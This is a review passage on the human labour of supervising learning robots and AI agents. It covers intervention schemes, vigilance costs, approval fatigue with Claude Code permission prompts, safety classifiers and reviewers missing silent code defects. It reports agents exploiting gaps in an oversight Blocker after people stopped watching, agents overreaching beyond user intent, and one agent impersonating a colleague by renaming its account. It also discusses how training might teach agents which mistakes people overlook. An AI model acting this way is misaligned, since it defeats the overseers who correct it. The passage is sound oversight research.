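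*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces human takeovers with software. Its system, AutoSERL, compares the robot's position with a moving section of one recorded demonstration. If the robot strays more than 2 cm, the software guides it to the nearest point of that section, unless this would take it backwards. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the software returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The software permanently stops intervening once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

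The comparison was HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method in which a person gives 20 demonstrations and takes over during training. The table shows how long each method had to train to succeed in 50 out of 50 attempts.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min |
| Insert a power plug | 8 min | 8 min |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
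| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
| Open a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

AutoSERL took 154 minutes in total, compared with 237 for HIL-SERL. One policy inserted the power plug in 54 steps, fewer than the 99 in the demonstration. However, everything in these tests started in the same position in every attempt, which is easier than most real work. In a separate test with the power plug, AutoSERL also worked when starting positions varied by up to 3 cm. People still had to label successful attempts by hand.

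Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one demonstration cannot teach recovery from many different failures. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a system that instead learns from past interventions. When progress stalls for a while, the system guides the robot towards a promising situation stored in its memory. Liu and colleagues note that such a system can become much less reliable when a failure is unlike those in its training data.

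### Which tasks still need full control

Iavorskaia and colleagues removed parts of Res-HIL one at a time on the easy peg task. The complete method reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the penalty for takeovers, it reached 92% after 30 minutes. When the adjustments no longer copied the operator's movements, it reached only 20%, although the operator was still taking over and the penalties still applied. So in this precise task, the robot learned far more from the operator's movements than from the timing of the takeovers. RLIF learned its own peg task without copying, so copying isn't always necessary. In both experiments, though, an operator was steering the robot through the difficult part.

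Full control is hardest to replace when success depends on touch. OopsieRecover's programs describe where objects are but not how hard they press on each other, so they could not express an instruction to push until the plug clicks. AutoSERL learned to insert plugs without takeovers, but only because its software could replay one insertion that a person had already steered. Its method also controls only the arm's movement. For work with the fingers, operators still take over, using aids like HandITL to keep the robot's grip steady.

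### Less correcting, but as much watching

In nearly all of these methods, the supervisor has to watch as closely as before. Easy-IIL reduced people's actions by about 90%, but their workload ratings only halved. The remaining workload probably comes partly from watching, since people still had to spot attempts that were about to fail, and even people who are just waiting score above zero on the questionnaire.

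Supervisors could spend less time watching if a robot asked for help and they answered with a sentence. A stop signal can't reduce watching, because the person who sends it must already be watching.

Lighter signals can make lapses of attention more harmful. When the supervisor overlooks a mistake, HG-DAgger learns nothing from it, but RLIF gives it a score of 0, the highest possible, and so treats it as acceptable. Pronovost and colleagues found that RIFT tolerated many missed interventions in simulation. Those misses were random, however, and a tired person is more likely to keep missing the same subtle mistakes.

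## How does the human labour grow as the agent improves?

A better robot needs fewer corrections, but its supervisor has to watch more successful attempts to see each failure. Suppose every attempt lasts one minute. If the robot fails 5% of the time, the supervisor sees a failure every 20 minutes on average. If it fails 0.1% of the time, the average wait is 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.

### Why the last failures cost most

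Suppose also that 50 corrections halve the failure rate and that each takes 15 seconds. The supervisor then steers for 12.5 minutes per halving whatever the robot's current failure rate, but the time spent watching depends heavily on that rate.

| Failure rate | Wait between failures | Watching needed for 50 corrections | The same, if the supervisor misses three failures in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
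| 5% | 20 minutes | 17 hours | 24 hours |
| 1% | 1.7 hours | 83 hours | 119 hours |
| 0.1% | 17 hours | 833 hours | 1,190 hours |

In the baggage-screening experiment, people missed the rarest targets three times in ten. That rate is probably too high for the top row and may be too low for the bottom one, where whole shifts can pass without a failure and the vigilance decrement has plenty of time to set in. The supervisor in the bottom row watches for about 30 working weeks and steers for 12.5 minutes of that time.

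Six halvings bring a failure rate of 5% down to about 0.08%. If the supervisor misses nothing, the sixth takes 533 hours of watching, slightly more than the first five together. The assumed 50 corrections per halving could be too high or too low. A few corrections might be enough if most of the remaining failures have one cause. If the causes are many and unrelated, which seems more likely late in training, each correction fixes less and the hours of watching rise faster.

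Even confirming with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 successes in a row, or 50 hours of one-minute attempts.

### An estimate from Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made the first careful estimate of this labour in reinforcement learning. They wanted an agent to learn a video game without ever causing a "catastrophe", their term for anything its overseer considers unacceptable. Dying in an Atari game does no real harm, so they chose the catastrophes themselves. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

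A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to copy the person's decisions and took over while the agent played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it reduced the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but never to zero.

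Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where points came more easily than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the animal that chases it. The Blocker had probably seen few examples of that position. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A few hours of human oversight can therefore leave gaps that an agent finds by trial and error much later, after the human has stopped watching.

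Their formula for the human time is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes to judge one frame, ρ is the number of frames seen for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The human labour was this low only because the agent was bad at the game. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach every ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for a year or more.

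Their experiments also give a reason to keep the Blocker running. An agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games, because it kept forgetting how bad the outcome was. But the Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe that several other agents attempted, including one agent that had learned to seek catastrophes out, so a team could spread the four hours over many agents.

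The formula suggests that labour would fall if people judged faster, training needed fewer examples, or failures happened more often while someone was watching. Saunders and colleagues recommended the last, using agents that look for catastrophes early in training. Robot trainers have since found a simpler way to do this.

### What a task costs now

*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compiles the human effort reported for several real-robot systems and adds the effort its own system required. People take over from the robot during practice in HIL-SERL and in ConRFT, a method for adapting VLAs, but not in RL-100.

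| System | Task | Demonstrations | Practice after that | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Clip a cable | 20 | 28,000 steps | 1.25 hours |
| ConRFT | Insert a wheel | 30 | 80–120 attempts | 1 hour |
| RL-100 | Pour | 64 | 870 attempts | 9.3 hours |
| RL-100 | Make orange juice | 109 | 1,781 attempts | 31.5 hours |
| *Mulligan* | Insert a marker into a holder | 100 | 250 attempts | 1.5 hours |
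| *Mulligan* | Seat a rope in two clips | 100 | 500 attempts | 4.1 hours |

These hours understate the labour, some more than others. HIL-SERL and ConRFT do not report how many corrections people made or how long they spent in control. The *Mulligan* figures cover only recorded motion. Ankile and colleagues timed one session of 200 attempts with the rope, which took 5.2 hours and produced 104 minutes of motion. The other three and a half hours, about a minute per attempt, went on resets, placing objects and pauses. At that rate, the 4.1 hours in the table would become about 12.

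The tasks also differ in how much the starting position varies. HIL-SERL's cable varied by 4 cm and 10 degrees, while the marker could lie at any angle anywhere in an area of 15 by 30 cm. When Ankile and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on two simulated versions of a nut-and-peg task, it reached 94% success with a narrow range of starting positions and 2% with a broad one. An hour or two of practice may therefore be enough for a workpiece in a fixture but not for an object lying loose on a table.

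*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung et al., 2026) reports the shortest times. A large pretrained model needed an average of 19.1 minutes of practice data per task across eight tasks, such as flipping an egg and plugging in a string of lights. The operator's interventions fell to zero during training, and every final policy succeeded in 30 of 30 trials. The 19 minutes exclude resets and any demonstrations needed to bring the model to about 40% success before practice began. Thirty successes in a row are weaker evidence than they look, because a policy that fails 9% of the time would achieve them in about one in 17 such tests.

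Longer tasks take far more human labour. To train a policy to assemble cardboard boxes, Amin and colleagues collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an expert ready to intervene in each of two rounds. If each attempt took five minutes (the tests allowed ten), the 720 supervised attempts alone would take 60 hours. The final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at folding the box and at labelling it.

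*BEE* (2026) compares methods on an equal budget of about 20 recorded correction episodes and a fixed number of practice attempts per task. More papers could do this, ideally measuring the budget in hours of human time.

Nearly all these totals cover the stage where improvement takes relatively little human labour, when the robot still fails often or the tests are too short to show how often it fails. Hardly any published figures cover the labour needed to reduce the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%.

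### Starting where the robot fails

*Mulligan* makes failures more frequent while someone is watching. Ankile and colleagues found that failures cluster. One of their policies succeeded 86% of the time, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions, so it must have failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and about 1% elsewhere. A supervisor who places the objects at random sees a failure about every seven attempts, compared with about every two for one who stays in the difficult quarter.

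The person who watches the robot usually places the objects too, so the choice costs nothing extra. HELP's Floor Operator already set up difficult scenes from memory, and *Mulligan* turns this into a procedure:

- The operator records 100 demonstrations from evenly spread starting positions.
- In each round, the robot first makes 50 attempts without help, which shows where it fails.
- The operator then supervises 50 more attempts (100 with the rope). Some start exactly where the robot has just failed, and the rest start as far as possible from every position tried before.
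- If a correction would teach only how to recover from a large mistake, such as a dropped marker, the operator also returns the objects to the same starting position and demonstrates the whole task.

After five rounds, a policy trained with HG-DAgger from random starting positions inserted the marker in 42% of trials. With *Mulligan*'s starting positions, the same learning method reached 64%, or 76% when a value function also chose among the policy's proposed movements. The gains were smaller for threading a nut onto a peg (62%, 70% and 72%) and for the rope (18%, 28% and 34%). Each figure comes from 50 trials, so the final differences on these two tasks could be due to chance. Across all rounds, however, *Mulligan*'s starting positions gave significantly better results on all three tasks.

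Although the number of supervised attempts was the same, *Mulligan*'s extra demonstrations meant that people steered for 8% to 28% longer in total. *Mulligan* also depends on the 50 unaided attempts per round, which someone has to set up and judge. These add little or no work for a team that already tests its policy every round, but other teams should count them as labour.

The table shows how the supervisor's work shifts, measured as the recorded seconds of policy control for each second of human control.

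| Task | Random starts, round 1 | Random starts, round 5 | *Mulligan*, round 1 | *Mulligan*, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a marker | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Thread a nut | 2.4 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Seat a rope | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

With random starts, the time supervisors spent watching per second of steering doubled on the marker task and tripled on the nut task, the two tasks the robot learned fairly well. This ratio also rose with *Mulligan*, but from a lower level. The rope policy never became good enough for its supervisor to be idle.

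This approach saves the most time when failures cluster tightly. If a robot that fails 0.1% of the time still had 95% of its failures in a quarter of the starting positions, the wait between failures would fall from 17 hours to 4.4. Each halving of the failure rate would still double the wait, unless the difficult region shrank as the robot improved. The approach also requires failures to depend on something the operator can arrange, which rules out causes such as a glare that appears for ten minutes each afternoon.

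With a person ready to step in, 98% of the supervised attempts succeeded, so a company could count part of the labour as production.

### Which changes remove the watching

Other ways to save labour affect different parts of the supervisor's job.

| Change | What it removes | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting at known failures | Much of the idle watching | Watch, correct and reset |
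| Learning from a fleet's own successes | Correcting | Judge results, watch for danger, reset |
| Retrying without a reset | Some correcting and resetting | Watch for danger, clear up what the robot cannot |
| Creating failures and corrections in simulation | Watching and correcting | Build the simulation |
| Automatic success checks | Judging each result | Correct, reset, watch for danger |
| Automatic resets | Resetting | Watch and correct |

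Pooling data from many robots does not by itself reduce the human labour of watching them. If 96 robots each fail once in 1,000 one-minute attempts, a failure occurs about every ten minutes, so collecting failures takes less calendar time. But each failure still takes about 17 robot-hours to appear, and if someone has to be watching the right robot when it fails, the labour per failure is the same as with one robot.

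Human labour falls when nobody has to catch failures as they happen. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the software needed only a verdict on each finished attempt. Across the five tasks, this stage cut the average failure rate from 19.0% to 2.7% with no new corrections. With 16 robots packing phones, success was 86.7% when failures determined which successful moments the policy practised most, and 64.2% when it practised all of them equally. But the method needs many attempts. With only eight robots, policies for two of the tasks ended up worse than they had started.

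Amin and colleagues combined unaided practice with difficult starting positions. Their robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down when the shirt lay in a particular way. They started every attempt from that position, collected 600 attempts in each of two rounds and reached 97% success without human corrections. People still had to lay out the shirt and judge the result for each of the 1,200 attempts.

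*FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the resets. After a failure, the robot returns its arm to the starting pose, leaves the objects where they are, adjusts its policy for a few seconds to avoid the movements that probably caused the failure, and tries again. On six simulated tasks, this raised average success from 47% to 63%. Trying again without the adjustment reached 59%, so most of the gain came from the extra attempts. The approach works much better for a can that has been knocked over than for one that has rolled off the table.

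Simulation can remove the need for people to watch and correct the robot, because software can cause a failure on purpose and then work out the recovery. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) produced 6,392 recovery episodes this way. For real robots, they found friction, liquids and soft objects too hard to script, so people set up the failures by hand and steered the robot out of them. This still saves the operator from waiting for a failure, since they can create one in seconds.

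Automatic success checks are now common in real-robot practice. Dong and colleagues wrote a rule for each task. For scooping sweets, the software identifies the sweets by colour, then checks that the raised scoop contains some and that enough of them leave it over the target container. The rules were right more than 95% of the time, which is good enough while the robot fails often. Late in training, such rules have the same weakness as help requests with a fixed rate of false alarms. If a checker has a 5% error rate and the robot fails once in 1,000 attempts, about 50 of the 51 attempts the checker rejects will be good. A reviewer could still save a lot of work by checking 51 recordings instead of 1,000, but the rejections would be mostly noise as a training signal.

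Reducing the work of resets may now be the best way to save labour. In the session that Ankile and colleagues timed, work between attempts took two-thirds of the time, and unlike correcting, this work does not shrink as the policy improves. Dong and colleagues automated resets for some tasks and did them by hand for others. A robot can pull out a plug it has inserted, but a person has to clean up an egg that has fallen on the floor.

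With automatic checks and resets, a robot could practise overnight, but only if nobody has to watch for danger. Automating the corrections, as AutoSERL does, does not by itself remove the need to watch. Even the system in *UniIntervene++* keeps human takeover as a safety backstop, which works only if someone is watching. Where a robot could hurt somebody, the hours of watching therefore grow with the hours it runs, however few corrections it needs.

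## Can people supervise agents that are faster or more capable than they are?

A person has to keep watching any robot that could hurt somebody, but this helps only if that person can recognise a mistake and act in time. A supervisor who is merely too slow for the agent could still point out the mistake in a slowed-down recording, but one who is less capable than the agent may not recognise it even after studying it for an hour.

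### Too fast to stop

People take about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, but much longer to take control, because they first have to work out what is happening. Hickert and colleagues allowed a remote driver five to eight seconds to take control. A robot that carries out 20 actions a second would complete about five before its supervisor could press a stop button, and 100 to 160 before the supervisor had control.

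Most robots that learn from people are slow, because people steer robots slowly and the robots copy the pace of the demonstrations. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to let robots work faster than their demonstrations. Speeding up a policy's planned movements works badly on its own, because the arm lags behind its commands and ends up in positions the policy has never seen. SAIL therefore learns the positions the arm reached in the demonstrations, instead of the ones the operator commanded, and follows them with a more precise controller. It also slows down for delicate parts of the task, which it recognises from intricate movements in the demonstrations or from a plan to open or close the gripper.

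In simulation, the system finished a lifting task in an average of 0.61 seconds, compared with 2.23 seconds for an ordinary policy. On real robots it ran up to 3.2 times as fast as the demonstrations. Over seven real tasks with 10 trials each, its success rate averaged 69%, compared with 49% for an ordinary policy that the team simply sped up. The real-robot tests did not include runs at the original speed, so they do not show how much the extra speed reduced the success rate.

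The robot put fruit on a plate in 8.5 seconds, compared with about 23 seconds at the pace of the demonstrations. If a supervisor needs five seconds to take control, that is about a fifth of the slow attempt and more than half of the fast one. The simulated lifting task would be over before anyone could take control.

Nobody supervised these robots and they did not learn from corrections, so the results concern deployment. A training team could supervise at a human pace and speed up the policy afterwards, much as Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues sped up policies that had learned from demonstrations. But some failures appear only at high speed. In one simulated task, the robot sometimes moved so fast that it threw a can out of the workspace. A supervisor who watched only slow attempts would not see that failure, so the training data would contain no correction for it.

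Software agents pose a different problem. They can usually wait for a person, but they produce a lot of work to check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. On average, each user instruction led to about 10 actions, and sometimes more than 100. It also led to about 2,400 words of output on average, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

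Agents also sometimes work for long stretches between instructions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2%. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists two browser agents, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, as giving users no way to take part once a task is running.

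### Approving without looking

Coding agents can pause and ask permission before they run a command, much as robots ask for help in robot-gated training. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

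A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If 97% of the commands were safe and users rejected the other 3%, they would be doing their job perfectly. A better test is to plant a bad request and see whether users refuse it, which Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

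Anthropic's automated classifier, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison may underrate people, since the testers were working on a practice project and had nothing of their own to lose. It also comes from Anthropic, which was explaining why it was about to remove most of the approval requests. But even if careful users blocked three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026.

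Many users had already stopped approving commands one by one. Of active command-line users, 62% had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article on Anthropic's usage data, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and that the share was over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. With experience, users seem to move from answering requests to stepping in when they see a problem, which makes their supervision more like the human-gated kind.

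All these figures come from people using finished products. They would matter for training if a developer treated each approval as a sign that the agent had acted well.

### When the mistake is hard to see

People who supervise robots already face a version of the capability problem. In the Q-OIL experiments, trained policies usually chose different actions from the people who had corrected them, so a disagreement does not show whether the person or the policy is wrong. But a robot's final result is often easy to judge (for example, a peg is either in the hole or not), whereas software can look finished and be wrong.

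Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic checks, and a comment exposed the problem. In the other two it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

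One task was to calculate the running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

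| Stage | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Started | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Very few skipped checking altogether. Most of the losses came from checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, the evidence of the defect was on the screen and the participant misread it.

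Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Eye movements and heart signals did not reliably distinguish these cases, so a system could not easily use them to detect when a supervisor is missing something.

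A visible failure may briefly sharpen attention. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the group with a task in between had only six people. Another reason for doubt is that participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. If the effect of the failure had merely worn off, detection should have returned to about that level, not dropped to 9%.

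The coding agent did not learn from these sessions, so the study concerns deployment. But if its developer had trained it on which solutions people accepted, 43 defective programs would have counted as good work.

A supervisor doesn't have to know everything the agent knows. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people in software jobs reached what the study calls verified success in about 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%. Knowing the subject mattered more. The rate was 15% in sessions where the user seemed a novice at the task, and 28 to 33% in sessions rated intermediate or higher. But passing tests, committed code and the user's own approval all count as evidence of success, and work with an unnoticed defect can have all three. The figures are therefore better evidence that people can direct an agent than that they can catch its mistakes.

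### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with use. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have to oversee agents while they work. Agents can take costly or irreversible actions, reviewers cannot reliably catch mistakes from the output alone, and testers cannot try every possible sequence of steps in advance.
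2. Doing this well takes sustained attention, an accurate picture of what the agent is doing, and enough expertise to judge it.
3. Current agents make this very hard. They produce plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them, and the person is usually trying to get their own work done at the same time.
4. Relying on agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires, because people get less practice at weighing evidence and at doing the work themselves.
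5. The more an agent can do, then, the less prepared its overseer is to step in when it matters.

The conclusion is a version of the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues infer that developers should take the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of their agents.

The approval figures support the claim that current agents are hard to oversee, but the evidence that relying on agents weakens people's abilities is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss in other kinds of automation and early studies of generative AI, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These studies don't show that a person who oversees a coding agent for a year becomes worse at catching its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to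 agents fixed silent defects about as often as others, though 36 participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

How much human oversight an agent needs while it works also depends on the job. A person can check a draft report after the agent finishes, but has to check a payment before it goes out.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training, though they do not measure it. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve or reject what they do. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make mistakes even harder to notice. An agent might even learn which failures people tend to overlook. Robot training with RLIF has a similar weakness, because an overlooked mistake gets the highest possible score.

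They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. There is some evidence of adaptation. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that gain may come from practice, and people rarely get such prompt and honest feedback at work.

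Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records are necessary but not sufficient, because people seldom read explanations closely, explanations can be wrong, and no interface eliminates the fatigue of a long session. The Dissanayake study supports this view, since some participants misread the decisive evidence when it was in front of them.

The remaining objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at aligning agents with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that the usual training method depends on ratings from the same tired overseers. They also note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI models, which leaves people less able to correct the training. But that shift would also give tired human approvals less influence on the training.

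### How much review a reliability target needs

Even when people can recognise an agent's mistakes, somebody has to decide which of its work they should review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. They tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered each question and stated its confidence. The software accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest for review.

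The reliability of the whole arrangement is

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct, rather than having clinicians review the answers. They set each threshold on half of the cases, aiming 5 percentage points above the target as a safety margin, and tested it on the other half. The table compares two systems at a target of 76%.

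| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Share of cases reviewed | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 84% | 78% |
| Reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest accuracy after review that would still meet the target | 68% | 81% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence is a less reliable sign of when it is wrong. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was nearly unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.12). A more capable agent is therefore not necessarily easier to supervise.

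The share of cases that need review rises steeply with the accuracy target. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases for review. Much of this follows from the assumptions, because the target plus the safety margin comes to 90%, which is also the assumed accuracy after review. Answers accepted without review were less accurate than that, so a system could reach 90% only by sending nearly every case for review. An organisation that wants higher reliability would need better reviewers as well as more of them.

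The benefit of review depends heavily on whether 90% is realistic, because it shrinks quickly when reviewers miss mistakes. Suppose reviewers catch 39% of mistakes, as the programmers did with silent defects, and never make a correct answer wrong. Roughly 46% of the answers that Sonnet 5 would send for review were already right, so about 67% would be right afterwards, just short of the 68% it needs. Clinicians who know that an answer is doubtful may well do better than programmers who don't know which code is faulty. Like the coding studies, this study concerns deployment.

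### Weighing the remedies

Most proposed remedies help with an agent that is too fast. Fewer help when the mistake is hard to see.

| Remedy | If the agent is too fast | If the mistake is hard to see | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Helps | Helps little | Training |
| Ask for approval only before irreversible steps | Helps | Helps little | Deployment |
| Review the work afterwards | Helps if the damage can be undone | Helps if the record shows the mistake | Both |
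| Let software choose what people see | Helps | Helps if the software sees the mistake | Deployment |
| Judge outcomes, not steps | Helps | Helps if the outcome is easy to check | Mainly training |

**Slowing the agent down** already works in training. Saunders and colleagues slowed their Atari games so that a person could block dangerous moves, and ThriftyDAgger's simulator waited for each keypress. Slowing a real robot only for delicate movements takes less time than slowing it throughout, and it can also help the robot succeed. When Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues removed the slowdown in simulation, success fell by up to 31 percentage points. But people can miss mistakes even when they have extra time. The coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me* waited until its users were satisfied, and they still missed 61% of the silent defects.

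**Asking for approval only before irreversible steps** would leave people with fewer decisions, which they might take more seriously. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests, though this may be because people have stronger opinions about plans. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later, so fewer requests might prevent the decline but still leave people approving most dangerous commands.

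*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by users of an agent called OpenClaw, describes one person whose single rule for outgoing messages was "nothing sends without a human". It found that checks before or after a run caused little trouble, but some users complained of being asked again to approve steps they had already authorised.

Someone also has to decide which steps need approval, and users may not be the best people to do it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote permission rules in advance with participants who reviewed actions one at a time. In the initial sample of 94 people, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the task required. When an overreaching action led to an approval request, people who had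 written rules approved it 67% of the time, while people who reviewed each action approved it 40% of the time. Perhaps the rule writers assumed that their rules had already dealt with the danger.

**Reviewing the work afterwards** removes the time pressure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI model's reading of the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of software agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. If the AI model's readings are right, a reviewer could have found evidence of the mistake in most of these records.

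A supervisor who finds a mistake may still be unable to undo it. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that needed to ask a colleague a question. It renamed its own administrator account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's memory would not have restored the account's name. Irreversible mistakes matter less in training, where the aim is a better next version. VR-DAgger's supervisors, for example, correct failures that happened in simulation and did no harm.

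**Software that chooses what people see** has the most direct evidence in its favour, from the test in which auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people refused 13.6%. In tests by Anthropic's engineers, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

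When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for approval. This setup takes little human attention, but people no longer see the actions the classifier allows. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

An agent's own confidence can also help select cases for human review, but only if it varies enough to distinguish cases that need review from those that don't. In the READY tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values across its answers, and it could meet the 76% target only by sending every case for review.

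Judging outcomes instead of steps has worked well in robot training, for example when Amin and colleagues' robot practised folding T-shirts without corrections. Someone who could not steer a robot at three times human speed can still see whether the shirt is folded. In software, the same approach lets silent defects through, because people check the visible result, which can look right even when the code is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing users which requirements the automatic checks have not covered, though they did not test this.

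Whichever remedy an organisation chooses, it can check whether its supervisors are supervising effectively. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes giving reviewers harmless but plainly wrong requests, with the actions blocked, to see whether they notice. For agents that hand over control, it proposes measuring both how long people take to respond and how long they take to become competent at the controls. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planted errors, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that an employer could use the same data to monitor staff. Planted errors might also help people find real ones by making errors less rare, but neither paper tests this.
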